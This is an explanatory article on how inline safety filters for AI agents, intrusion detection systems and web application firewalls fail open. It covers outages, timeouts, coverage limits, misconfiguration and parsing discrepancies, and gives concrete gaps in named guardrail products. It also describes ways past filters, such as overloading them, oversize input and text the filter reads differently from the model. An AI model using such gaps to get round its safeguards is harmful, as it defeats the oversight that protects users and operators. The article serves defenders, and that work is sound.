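# How inline AI safety filters fail open: outages, timeouts, misconfiguration and evasion

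## What an inline safety filter does, and what it means to fail open

An inline safety filter is software that sits between a user, an AI model and the model's tools, and can stop a message or an action before it takes effect. The industry usually calls it a guardrail. Some filters are lists of rules, and others are classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. The filter returns a verdict on each item it examines, typically allow or block, and the surrounding system acts on it.

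A filter is also a program that can crash, run slowly or have the wrong settings, and requests keep arriving while it isn't working properly. If the system lets items through unchecked during that time, engineers say it fails open.

### The checkpoints on one request

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to find a supplier's invoice and pay it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, here a mailbox and a payment system. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points where a filter can examine such a task: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the output.

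The input filter checks the clerk's message before the model receives it. The model then proposes a tool call to search the mailbox, and another filter can check the action and its data before anything reaches the mailbox. The supplier's email comes back as the tool response. This text comes from outside and may contain planted instructions meant for the model rather than the clerk, so a filter checks for them here. The payment is a second tool call and needs its own check. Finally, the output filter checks the answer that the clerk will see.

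Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing rules about agents, divides the same process more finely, into eight interception points: start-up, input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, output, and shutdown. At each point, a policy can allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it. The format has so many points because an action's risk depends on what the agent has already read. A password that is harmless for posting meeting notes becomes dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential file, and a filter that checked only the user's first message would miss this change in risk.

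The check on the tool call matters most, because a payment or a deletion may be impossible to undo. In *AgentTrust*, a design for a filter between an agent and its tools, Yang (2026) points out that a model can regenerate a bad sentence, but nobody can recall data already sent to a third party's server.

### Filters that block and monitors that record

A monitor examines the same material as a filter but cannot block it. IT Brief UK describes one that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents. It reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff. If that monitor breaks down, OpenAI loses warnings, but no additional material gets through. By contrast, OpenAI's Auto-review checks the actions of its coding agent Codex and can refuse them. According to OpenAI, Auto-review gives a reason for each refusal, Codex then finds an acceptable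 solution in more than half of cases, and repeated refusals end the run.

Often a setting determines whether a classifier can block text or only monitor it. For models, but not agents, Foundry offers a choice between "annotate" and "annotate and block". The same classifier examines the same text under both settings, but under "annotate" it only monitors.

Timing can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that in its agent-building kit, input guardrails run in parallel with the model by default. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools before the guardrail triggers. Developers who want the check to finish first have to switch to blocking mode. In parallel mode, the filter can still stop the rest of the job, so it is inline for the final answer, but it may be too late to prevent a tool action such as a payment.

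### Open, closed and the trouble with "safe"

The image behind the terms is a door with an electric lock. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article by Google engineers, describe a building exit that normally needs a badge and unlocks in a power failure so that people can leave. That door fails open. A bank vault whose badge reader cannot reach the access database refuses everyone, so it fails closed. For an inline filter, the same choice arises whenever no verdict comes back. An error message or a timeout is not a verdict. A system that lets the item through in that situation fails open, and one that stops it fails closed. (A filter that cannot load a new configuration may also fail stale, by continuing with the last one known to work.)

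As Treynor and colleagues point out, which of these is safe depends on the door, and the word "safe" has caused some confusion. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin for the research buildings of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses "fail safe" for a lock that is unlocked when the power is off and "fail secure" for one that is locked. NIH recommends fail secure locks for most doors, including those of biocontainment areas, provided that people can still get out. A lock can keep people out while letting others leave because the two groups are on opposite sides of the door, whereas harmless and harmful requests reach a filter from the same side.

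In computer security, "fail-safe" came to mean nearly the opposite of what it means to a locksmith. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so access is denied unless a rule grants it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter.

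Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice some mistakes sooner than others. A faulty mechanism that works by granting permission tends to refuse access, so users complain at once, whereas one that works by exclusion tends to allow access, and in normal use nobody may ever find out. The argument applies with some force to AI filters, since a classifier that looks for harmful text and passes everything else works by exclusion. Yang's design deliberately defaults to allowing when no rule matches and no risk pattern appears, though an operator can change that.

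Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a check on every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a filter is most likely to be missing.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, says that developers usually make a system fail open because they want it to "fail functional", that is, to keep working and keep administration and support costs down. MITRE objects that, at the very least, this gives administrators a false sense of security. The entry also notes that, as of 2008, there were few public reports of the weakness because design flaws are hard to fix and seldom come to light.

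There is also a serious case against always failing closed. Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* argues that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed a system whose purpose is to use information. Refusing someone a file leaves them no worse off than before, but refusing them control of a machine may be disastrous. Massacci's example is the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash, in which the pilots tried to override faulty stall-prevention software and could not. An AI agent that loses permission halfway through moving a company's records can also leave a mess, so denying access is safe only if it is safe to leave the job half-finished.

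Yang addresses this by adding a "review" verdict. If the filter crashes, or the model that judges hard cases times out or cannot be reached, the action goes to a person or a second policy for review. The action does not run in the meantime, so an unanswered review amounts to failing closed. For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says developers should fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

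### A missing verdict and a wrong one

A working filter can still miss a harmful item. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a working filter allows, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Developers lower both with better rules, better training data or a larger classifier. None of that helps when the filter is down. Whether items get through then depends on a setting that someone chose, perhaps years earlier and perhaps without knowing it.

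Evasion through a parsing discrepancy, where the filter and the system behind it interpret the same data differently, fits neither description neatly. The filter runs and returns a verdict that may even be correct for what the filter read, but the model or tool then reads something else. A fail-closed setting does not help because no error occurs. These cases count as misses, but fixing them requires making both sides interpret the data the same way.

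Seven causes account for most of the ways in which harmful material gets past a filter without a proper examination:

- An outage: the filter, or some service that it needs, is down.
- A deadline: the filter is running but does not answer within the time that the system allows.
- A coverage limit: the filter does not look beyond a certain size, count, route or type of content.
- Misconfiguration: the filter is running with settings that do not do what the operator intended.
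- Silent disablement: the filter is off, or no longer applies, and its operators believe that it is working.
- A parsing discrepancy: the filter examines one reading of the data and its target acts on another.
- Routing around: people who find the filter slow or obstructive send their work by a path that avoids it.

Only an outage or a missed deadline produces an error that the system could react to. If content falls outside the filter's coverage, the filter is disabled, or a request takes a route around it, the system doesn't call the filter, so a setting for handling failures may never apply.

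Product documentation has examples of several of these. In OpenAI's kit, tool guardrails cover developer-defined function tools, but not hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. OpenAI also warns that output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer and input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain, so an input filter on the third agent never runs.

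In Foundry, a guardrail that an operator assigns to an agent entirely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model has a control for violent content, but the agent's guardrail applies that control only to input and output, so nothing scans the agent's tool calls or tool responses for violence. Some controls still in preview, such as the one that checks whether an answer is grounded in its sources, work for models but have no effect on agents, even under the same guardrail. The severity settings are also easy to get wrong, because Microsoft's table describes "Low" both as flagging everything of low severity and above and as the least restrictive choice. A filter set that way would stop the most content.

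There is less evidence about routing around filters. Koch (2026) asserts in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that "runtime safety that destroys usability will be bypassed in practice", which is plausible but not a measurement.

### How much failing open lets through

A short calculation shows when the failure setting matters. Let *m* be the miss rate, *u* the share of harmful requests that get no verdict, and *f* the fraction of those that the system lets through. The share of harmful requests that pass is then

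(1 − *u*)*m* + *uf*.

In an illustrative case, a filter misses 5% of the harmful requests it checks, failures leave 0.1% of requests without a verdict, and the system always fails open (*f* = 1). The share of harmful requests that pass is then 0.999 × 5% + 0.1% = 5.095%. Out of a million harmful requests, 50,950 pass, compared with 50,000 if the filter never failed and 49,950 if it failed closed. An operator with this filter would gain far more from lowering the miss rate than from changing the failure setting.

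That changes as the filter gets better. If it misses 0.1% of harmful requests and is absent as often as before, about 0.2% of harmful requests pass, half of them because the filter was absent.

It changes much more if the failures are not random. The formula uses *u* among harmful requests, while an operator's dashboard normally shows the rate among all requests, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter gives no verdict on exactly those 1,000. The dashboard would show a verdict on 99.9% of traffic, but *u* for the harmful requests would be 1, and all of them would get through.

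Real traffic is unlikely to be that tidy, but an attacker has reason to push it in that direction by choosing material that falls outside the filter's limits or by overloading the filter. MITRE gives an old example from networking. A switch normally sends each message only to its intended machine. If an attacker fills the switch's address table with forged addresses, the switch may start sending every message to every machine, which lets the attacker eavesdrop.

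A system that fails closed refuses harmless requests when a filter is unavailable. Suppose a request must pass three filters in series, each independently available 99.9% of the time. According to AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, the availability of a system that needs all its components is the product of their availabilities. Here that is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%, so a system that fails closed refuses roughly 3,000 requests in every million, which amounts to about 26 hours of refusals a year. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the outages are random, about three of the 3,000 refused requests are harmful and the rest are harmless. AWS cautions that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude, partly because components often do better than their stated availability.

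Twenty-six hours is a lot by the standards of large online services. Most of Google's services have a target of 99.99% availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, and Treynor and colleagues say every critical dependency should be ten times as reliable as the service that relies on it. Failing open is one of several remedies they list for a dependency that falls short, and it is a respectable choice from the point of view of the engineers who keep a service running.

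Another remedy is to make the filters more dependable. Three filters that each work 99.999% of the time would together refuse only about 30 requests in a million. The usual method is to run several copies of each filter. If copies fail independently, three that each work 99.9% of the time are almost never all down at once. But Treynor and colleagues note that in practice the correlation between failures is never zero. A network fault can disable many copies at once, and so can a bad configuration file sent to all of them.

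## Network intrusion detection: the 1998 analysis and its remedies

Network security engineers were already arguing about failing open in the 1990s. An intrusion detection system monitors a network by reading copies of packets, the small blocks in which computers exchange data, and alerts staff to possible attacks. Most products of the time searched for signatures, strings of characters that appear in known attacks. An intrusion prevention system does the same kind of analysis, but it is an inline filter, which sits in the path of the traffic and can drop an attack before it arrives.

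### Predicting what the receiver will do

Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that better signatures could not make these monitors reliable. A packet does harm only through what the receiving machine does with it, so a monitor has to predict how the receiver will treat each packet. It must do this from the traffic alone, because it runs on a different computer, often at a different point on the network.

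A monitor can't always predict whether a machine will accept a packet because, as Ptacek and Newsham put it, "there isn't enough information on the wire". A packet can carry a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that shows whether they arrived undamaged. Most operating systems discard a packet with a wrong checksum, but some older ones may accept it. Even if the monitor had a list of every operating system on the site, a machine that had run out of memory would discard packets it normally accepts, and the monitor would have no easy way to detect this.

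A monitor can be wrong in two ways about which data the receiver will accept, and both are parsing discrepancies. In what Ptacek and Newsham called insertion, the monitor accepts data that the receiver discards, and the extra characters can break up the string that a signature looks for. In what they called evasion, the monitor discards data that the receiver accepts, so it misses part of the attack.

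### Tests on four products

Ptacek and Newsham tried this on four popular products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder. Each test sent a target computer traffic imitating one well-known attack on web servers that all four products could recognise. In almost every test, the target served as the control by printing whatever data its own network software accepted. The monitor should have raised an alarm if the target printed the whole attack, and stayed silent otherwise.

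Two baseline tests sent the attack in plain form to confirm that the product was working. The other 25 varied how the packets arrived. A correct monitor would have raised an alarm in 20 of the 27 tests and no alarm in the other seven.

All four products passed the baseline tests but had serious failures in later ones. The starkest involved fragmentation, in which a network splits a large packet into pieces that the receiver must reassemble. No product detected the attack in any of the fragmentation tests it took. Ptacek and Newsham confirmed separately that Network Flight Recorder could reassemble fragments, but its pattern matching failed on fragmented traffic. Network Flight Recorder and RealSecure also accepted all the malformed data that the target refused. SessionWall-3 rejected that data, though Ptacek and Newsham suspected that an attacker could exploit its strictness too. They concluded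 that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four products.

The results are a poor guide to which product was best. Ptacek and Newsham warned against treating the number of failures as a score, since one bug could fail a whole group of tests. They had access to NetRanger only once, over the internet, and couldn't run many of the tests on it. The version of Network Flight Recorder they tested was a beta of a general monitoring tool.

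The tests also used only one target operating system, FreeBSD 2.2, so a product that failed a test with conflicting data might have interpreted that data correctly for a different system. If anything, this supports the argument, because no single way of interpreting the traffic is right for every machine on a mixed network.

Nine years later, Scarfone and Mell (2007) made much the same concession in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, official guidance from the US standards agency NIST. They described an organisation with 10 kinds of web server and 50 kinds of browser, where each of the 500 pairs could communicate differently. They wrote that a sensor would ideally interpret traffic exactly as the machines at each end do, and that imitating common servers and browsers makes products "slightly" more accurate.

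### Overload, slow input and loss of power

The other half of the 1998 argument is about what happens when the monitor stops. A firewall, which controls access to a network, can fail closed. If a good one crashes, nothing can get through, so the network stays protected. A passive monitor can't fail closed because the traffic doesn't pass through it. If an attacker crashes it or uses up its memory, packets keep flowing and nothing examines them. Ptacek and Newsham called such a system "inherently fail-open". None of their 27 tests tried to overload a product, but the design of passive monitors is enough to support the point.

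Several of the products, though passive, could respond to an attack by telling other equipment to block the sender's address. But attackers can forge addresses, and Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a forged attack could make the system cut off servers that its own network depends on. A passive sensor can also try to end a connection by telling both sides to close it, but according to Scarfone and Mell the message often arrives too late. They recommend inline sensors for organisations that want to stop attacks, and passive ones otherwise.

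Moving the sensor into the traffic path makes its failures visible to users. An overloaded passive sensor misses some packets, but users see no difference. It may also receive only part of the traffic because a network switch is misconfigured or too busy to copy everything. An inline sensor that drops packets disrupts the service, and a slow one delays everyone's traffic.

Scarfone and Mell advise organisations to choose inline sensors that can recognise a heavy load and respond by either passing certain kinds of traffic with partial or no analysis, which amounts to failing open for that traffic, or dropping low-priority traffic, which amounts to failing closed for it. They don't say which is better. They advise buyers to ask whether a vendor's stated maximum capacity refers to traffic that the product analyses or only to traffic that it monitors. These sensors cannot detect attacks inside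 encrypted traffic, so Scarfone and Mell recommend placing them where they can read the data before encryption or after decryption. NIST has since retired a 2012 draft revision, the 2007 text remains the final version, and some of its advice on products is dated.

A device in the path also cuts off the network behind it if it loses power, so manufacturers sell network cards with a hardware bypass. When the power fails, relays on the card connect the incoming and outgoing cables directly, and traffic flows past the device. Some cards also have a watchdog timer, which triggers the bypass if the inspection software stops sending a regular signal.

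Like an office door that unlocks in a power failure, this setup lets traffic through when the inspection system fails. A hospital that depends on its network for phones and patient records may well want that. But users whose connection still works have no reason to complain, so the operator needs a separate alarm to learn that inspection has stopped.

A device can also fall far behind its traffic while running normally. When software compares traffic with a complicated signature and a partial match fails, it may have to backtrack to an earlier point and try another match. Smith, Estan and Jha found in 2006 that some input made Snort, a widely used open-source detection system, backtrack so much that inspection became far slower. The vulnerability database GCVE (2007) describes the effect on Snort versions before 2.6.1 as "CPU consumption and detection outage".

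An attacker who can do this doesn't need to flood the network, because a small amount of traffic that is slow to process keeps the processor busy. As a defence, Smith, Estan and Jha proposed storing the partial comparisons that had already failed, so that Snort would not repeat them. This limits the extra work without changing what the signatures match. On an inline device, the same kind of input would hold up everything behind it until someone intervened or a timeout expired. Operators of these devices, like operators of slow AI guardrails, have to decide what happens to the queue.

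### Normalisation: leaving only one reading

Ptacek and Newsham saw no obvious solution to several of the problems they found. Evasion requires very odd traffic, but Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001) argued in *Network Intrusion Detection* that real networks also carry a fair amount of highly unusual but harmless traffic, so treating all odd traffic as an attack would often cause false alarms.

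They considered several alternatives, including running the detection software on every receiving machine. This removes the guesswork, because the software can find out what the machine accepted. But it means installing and managing the software across the whole site, and losing the great advantage of a few cheap monitors on the main links. A monitor could instead use a database of how each machine behaves. Building the database might be an immense task, because it would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application on the site.

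A monitor could also follow every possible reading in parallel. That works if a connection has only two possible readings from start to finish, but if each packet can independently be read in two ways, *n* packets have 2ⁿ readings, and 20 packets have more than a million.

Handley and colleagues' own proposal was a traffic normaliser, a device that sits in the path ahead of the monitor and rewrites the traffic to remove the ambiguity. It works roughly like this:

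1. It discards packets that break the rules of the protocol in ways that some receivers might tolerate, such as those with a wrong checksum.
2. It changes fields that different machines could treat differently. If the protocol requires a certain bit to be zero, the normaliser sets it to zero.
3. It holds fragments until it has the whole packet, and reassembles them itself.
4. It keeps a copy of data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. If the sender transmits the same portion again with different contents, the normaliser puts the original contents back.
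5. It forwards the result, which both the monitor and the receiver then use.

The normaliser forwards only one of two conflicting versions, so it needs no information about which one the receiver would have used.

Handley and colleagues looked for what needed normalising by going through each protocol's header, the set of labelled fields at the front of a packet. For each field, they asked what values it could hold, how an attacker might exploit them, and how a correction would affect legitimate traffic. They listed 73 normalisations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them. They included corrections even where they knew of no attack, in case they had missed one.

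### What normalisation costs

Holding fragments and unacknowledged data takes memory, and an attacker can try to fill it by starting many packets or connections and never finishing them. Handley and colleagues limit the memory for fragments and discard the oldest when it is full. A normaliser under attack starts a record of a connection only when a machine inside the site sends something, which an outsider can't easily fake.

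Because the normaliser is in the traffic's path, it can fail closed by dropping whatever it has no room to track. An attacker might then use it to cut off legitimate connections. Overloading the normaliser's processor is less dangerous, because this slows traffic without letting ambiguous packets through.

Restarts are harder to deal with because a normaliser that has just restarted has no record of the connections already in progress. One earlier design would have terminated them all. Operators can't avoid restarts entirely, so a patient attacker can keep a connection open until one happens. When a packet from outside arrives on an unknown connection, Handley and colleagues' normaliser removes its data and forwards the empty packet to the machine inside. If that machine confirms the connection exists, the normaliser starts a record, and the sender transmits the missing data again.

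Even then, the restarted normaliser can't reliably infer the scaling factor that two machines may have agreed on at the start of their connection, which affects how much data the receiver will accept. To be safe, it would have to prevent all machines from using scaling factors, which would slow down fast long-distance connections.

Handley and colleagues tested norm's speed on a PC costing less than $1,000, using 100,000 packets recorded at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The PC could copy 727,270 packets a second in memory without examining them. With every check switched on, norm processed 101,000 packets a second, or 397 megabits a second. That excludes the work of receiving and sending the packets, but the team judged it fast enough for a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. In the worst case, with the packets broken into tiny fragments and thoroughly shuffled,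 norm could take in only 41 megabits a second, so it would have to start dropping traffic under a heavy attack of that kind.

The normaliser also changes legitimate traffic constantly. In the Berkeley recording, norm made 112,308 changes to 100,000 packets, nearly all of them routine. Some routine changes still break things. For example, each packet has a counter that limits how many steps it can travel. Raising a low counter ensures that the packet reaches its destination, but also disables traceroute, which engineers use to find the path packets take. Handley and colleagues left such choices to each site. They worried that people would undervalue the protocols' original behaviour and give it up for short-term convenience.

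### From packets to text

They also found one ambiguity that no normaliser working at this level could resolve. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, lets a sender mark a character as urgent. A setting in the receiving application determines whether that character stays in the text, so the same packet may give the application "robot" or "root". Handley and colleagues doubted that this mattered much in practice, because the protocols they knew of kept the same setting for a whole connection, and a monitor could follow both readings. But the normaliser could not have determined which reading was right without information about the application.

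Like the 1998 monitor, a filter that reads text before a language model does is a separate program, and its verdict is useful only if it has examined what the model will receive. If the filter and the model's software decode characters differently, or cut off a long document at different points, the filter examines the wrong text. Web firewalls with size limits have a simpler version of this problem. Normalising the text can help, but only if the filter forwards the normalised copy to the model instead of the original. Developers can also apply the 1998 test method by recording the exact text that reaches the model and comparing it with what the filter examined.

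The method for finding ambiguities carries over only partly to AI filters. Handley and colleagues could list 73 normalisations because a packet header has a limited number of fields and a specification defines each one, though it omits some rare cases. Character encodings and file formats also have specifications, so engineers can go through them in the same way.

No specification defines how a model will interpret a sentence. The interpretation depends on the model's training and the rest of the conversation, and it may change with the next version. A filter has no list of fields to check, and no standard form would make every harmful request recognisable. The problem with "robot" and "root" is unusual in TCP but normal for a language model, because most of the interpretation happens in the application itself.

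Rewriting text is also riskier than rewriting packets, because tidying up a user's source code or rephrasing a question can change what the user asked for, while setting an unused bit to zero does no harm. Handley and colleagues set aside checking at the receiver because they wanted to know whether purely network-based detection could remain viable. Such checking may be more attractive for AI filters, since the receiver is a model that can serve many users. A filter with access to the model's own processing of the text would rely less on guesses about how the model interprets it.

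## Web application firewalls: size limits, parsers and failure settings

A web application firewall (WAF) is an inline filter for a website that examines whole web requests rather than the packets that carry them. It parses each request, separating the address, headers, cookies and body into fields, and compares those fields with its rules. Each rule names a field, a pattern and an action. For example, a rule might block any request whose search box contains a database command. If no rule blocks the request, the WAF normally forwards it to the application.

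AWS WAF, Amazon's web application firewall, receives requests through another Amazon service, such as a load balancer that spreads requests over several servers. According to AWS, AWS WAF then instructs that service to allow or block each request. Material can therefore escape examination if the service passes on only part of a request or gets no answer from AWS WAF.

### How much of a request AWS WAF examines

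If a request has a large body, the host service passes on only the beginning. The limit depends on the service, according to AWS's documentation:

| Host service | Default limit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Application Load Balancer | 8 KB | 8 KB or 64 KB (AWS's pages differ) |
| AppSync | 8 KB | 8 KB |
| CloudFront, API Gateway, Cognito, App Runner, Verified Access, Bedrock AgentCore Gateway | 16 KB | 64 KB |

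The maximum body size that can be inspected for a load balancer is uncertain because two AWS documents disagree. *Considerations for managing body inspection in Amazon WAF* gives a fixed limit of 8 KB, while a slightly newer copy of *Baseline rule groups* describes 8 KB as a default that customers can raise to 64 KB. Eight kilobytes (8,192 bytes) holds roughly 1,400 words of plain English, and photographs and office documents are usually far larger.

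Inspection limits apply to headers and cookies too. A rule that inspects all headers covers only the first 200 headers or the first 8 KB, whichever limit is reached first, so in a request with 205 headers AWS WAF cannot inspect the last five. When AWS WAF allows a request, the application receives all of it, including the part that AWS WAF never received.

Under these coverage limits, AWS WAF still returns a verdict, but bases it on only part of the request, and the sender controls the request's length.

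In March 2024, AWS (2024) doubled the default body inspection limit from 8 KB to 16 KB for four kinds of service at no extra charge. It also let customers raise the limit to 64 KB, though they pay extra for inspecting bodies over 16 KB. Whatever the limit, requests with larger bodies are only partly examined.

Coverage can also depend on the protocol. AWS WAF does not apply body rules to gRPC, which programs use to call one another. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, splits a body into frames. By default, AWS WAF inspects only the data that has arrived when the load balancer passes the request on. This default suits applications in which the server must reply before the client has finished sending.

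It also left a gap, which Amazon disclosed in June 2026 in AWS's *CVE-2026-13762 and CVE-2026-13763* (2026). A crafted HTTP/2 request could make AWS WAF inspect only part of the request body. Amazon fixed this itself for CloudFront, its content delivery network. For load balancers, it released a setting that makes the firewall wait for enough data before inspecting, which customers must enable, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-13763 Detail*. Amazon rated the load balancer flaw 7.9 out of 10 for severity. In November 2026, immediate inspection was still the default, although AWS recommended waiting in most cases.

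### One oversize upload

When a customer writes a rule that inspects the request body, AWS WAF offers three ways to handle a body over the size limit: Continue, Match and No match. Suppose a customer has a rule that blocks harmful scripts, and someone submits a 9,000-byte form, the size in AWS's example, through a load balancer with an 8 KB limit. The last 808 bytes, which are over the limit, contain a harmful script.

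With the Continue setting, AWS WAF inspects the first 8,192 bytes, finds no match and moves on to the next rule. If no other rule blocks the request and the firewall allows traffic by default, the application receives all 9,000 bytes, including the script.

With Match, AWS WAF treats the request as if it contained a script, without checking. Because the rule's action is Block, AWS WAF blocks the upload, and it would also block a harmless form of the same length. If the action were Allow, AWS WAF would let the script through.

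With No match, AWS WAF skips the rule. This is worse than Continue for the customer in this example, because the rule would also miss a script in the first 8,192 bytes. No match makes sense in a firewall that blocks everything by default and uses rules to grant exceptions, because an oversize request then does not get the exception.

Customers who use Amazon's web console have to choose one of the three, but anyone who sets up the firewall another way gets Continue by default. Amazon's ready-made rules for inspecting bodies also use Continue, but its core rule set includes a separate rule that blocks every body over 8 KB, which would stop the 9,000-byte form.

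That size rule is hard to apply on a site that accepts documents or pictures, so AWS explains how to make exceptions. It generally advises allowing only the oversize requests that the site needs and blocking the rest. AWS acknowledges that it cannot fully inspect the requests allowed this way. The exceptions will tend to be upload pages, where strangers send files, so the application needs its own checks there.

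AWS WAF also cannot reliably enforce a size limit larger than its inspection limit. An answer in the Amazon support forum thread *Can AWS WAF enforce request body size limits beyond its inspection threshold* explains that the application has to enforce a limit such as 1 MB, because the load balancer sends the firewall only the first 8 KB. In another thread, *WAF body limit rule*, a customer's rule to block files over 20 MB blocked a 950 KB file. The customer had probably chosen Match, which applies at the inspection limit, not at 20 MB.

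### When AWS WAF does not answer

A separate setting controls what happens when the load balancer gets no response from AWS WAF. According to AWS's *Integrations for your Application Load Balancer*, the load balancer fails closed by default, returning an error instead of forwarding the request. Customers who would rather keep the site running can turn on "WAF fail open".

If AWS WAF were unreachable, the person sending the 9,000-byte form would see an error page under the default setting. With the fail-open option on, the application would receive the whole form uninspected, including any script in the first line. The setting has no effect on oversize requests while the firewall is working, so a customer who chooses to fail closed can still receive 808 uninspected bytes if oversize requests are set to Continue.

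On 22 November 2020, AWS WAF had increased errors in its Irish region. According to IsDown's copy of the notices, *Elevated WAF Error Rates* (2020), Amazon reminded customers eight minutes after its first notice that they could switch their load balancers to fail open, and reported the first signs of recovery 67 minutes after the reminder. Customers had to decide during the incident whether the errors were worse than going without the firewall. Cloudsoft, a consultancy that had been through an outage in one of Amazon's data centre zones, thought the option would be useful for some applications, but put more weight on having client programs retry failed requests, which helps with brief failures and keeps the firewall's check in place.

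The option's name has also caused confusion. A configuration check in SentinelOne's *AWS Elastic Load Balancing (ELB)* treats having "WAF fail open" off as poor security practice. The reason given is that a WAF provides more control over requests, so the option seems to have been mistaken for the firewall itself. A customer who followed this advice would switch from failing closed to failing open.

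A single rule can fail open inside a firewall that is otherwise working. ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, limits how much its pattern matcher can backtrack, to defend against the kind of input that slowed Snort. It often runs the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), an open-source collection of general rules. In July 2026, OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released* (2026) disclosed that a crafted request could push 12 of these rules past the limit. ModSecurity then returned an error instead of a result, and the affected rule did not inspect the content.

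Lowering the limit would have saved processor time, but the rule would still have failed. The CRS team fixed the problem by rewriting the ambiguous part of the pattern. Coraza, another WAF that runs the same rules, was unaffected because its pattern matcher does not backtrack.

### Why the parsers disagree

A WAF and the application behind it use different parsers, usually written by different programmers. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested AWS WAF, Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity with six web application frameworks and found 1,207 bypasses that exploited parsing differences, none of them against AWS WAF.

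Such discrepancies persist partly because there are so many formats. A form with attachments, an XML document and a JSON message each have their own grammar, with optional and outdated features that one parser may support and another ignore. Applications also tend to be lenient about format. Akhavani and colleagues took 100 password-reset pages from popular websites, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and found that more than 90% of the sites they tested accepted a form in either of two formats. On those sites, the sender can choose which of the WAF's parsers handles the request.

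Some frameworks have no built-in parser for forms with attachments, so developers often write one. A WAF vendor cannot know how every customer's parser treats an odd request. Similarly, the monitors Ptacek and Newsham studied lacked the information to predict how every machine would treat an odd packet.

Akhavani and colleagues' remedy is HTTP-Normalizer, a program that sits in front of the WAF. It parses each form with a strict parser generated from the grammar in the published internet standards, and rejects any form that is malformed or depends on an outdated feature. It stores each accepted form in a structure that has room only for the necessary parts, which drops optional and outdated features, and then writes a new request from that structure. The WAF and the application both work from the rewritten request, as with the packet normaliser of 2001.

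They tested the normaliser on 63 requests that had got past a WAF, covering all 12 classes of bypass they had found for this type of form. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's WAF then blocked. It also accepted a set of valid forms from the test suites of three software projects.

This is good evidence that strict parsing closes the known gaps in one format, but weaker evidence that it would close new ones. Akhavani and colleagues did not run their automated search for discrepancies against the normaliser because they reasoned that the WAF would block anything outside the bypasses already found. But the normaliser rewrites requests, so the WAF would not be examining the same request as before.

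The effect on ordinary users is also unclear. The program is a proof of concept that handles only one type of form, and the valid forms in its test came from software projects rather than live traffic. It stopped most of the 63 requests by refusing them, so it would also refuse requests from a harmless but badly written client that made the same mistakes. Akhavani and colleagues accept that vendors have to allow for customers' compatibility needs, but argue that strictness need not reduce usability much.

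They cite AWS WAF as evidence that a commercial product can parse strictly enough. But their tests covered only HTTP/1.1, and the gap Amazon disclosed in 2026 was in HTTP/2.

### From a report to a fix

*About CVE-2026-52747 and 2026-52761* (Hegedus, 2026) describes a parsing discrepancy in ModSecurity. Its parser removed line breaks from ordinary form fields before the rules examined them. An application that kept the line breaks would receive different text, so a rule could miss an attack that depended on a line break. ModSecurity's checks for malformed forms raised no warning. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and released a fix in version 3.0.16.

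In early December 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-52747* listed the flaw as fixed in newer releases of Debian, a version of Linux that distributes ModSecurity, but not in the older release called bookworm. The maintainers had postponed that fix, calling the flaw a "minor issue" because it was a "WAF-rule bypass only". That view is reasonable if the WAF is a second line of defence behind a sound application, but less reasonable if a site relies on the WAF to cover a known flaw in its application.

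OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) describes another case, in which a rule that should have checked the character encoding of every part of a form checked only one. The team received the report on 2 January 2026 and, besides correcting the rule, tested the fix on three WAF engines and published it with an explanation on 6 January.

The mistake had gone unnoticed for years, so the team wrote 30 test cases and searched the other rules for the same mistake, finding none. It also began adding a check for the mistake to the tool that reviews new rules. The team had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

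### Installed but not blocking

In detection-only mode, a WAF compares requests with its rules and records the matches but blocks nothing. AWS WAF customers can do this for individual rules by setting the action to Count, and Amazon recommends testing new rules that way outside the live system. New rules often block harmless traffic. The July 2026 CRS release, for example, corrected a rule that had been blocking some browsers and programs because of a comma in the text they use to identify themselves.

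If nobody changes the setting after the trial, the firewall will keep recording attacks and letting them through. The vendor, rather than the customer, may have chosen the setting. In early December 2026, Amazon had set the rules for three of that year's vulnerabilities to Count in its ready-made rule group for known bad inputs, so a customer who installed the group and changed nothing would not block those attacks. Amazon does not explain why, but it was presumably still checking the rules for false blocks.

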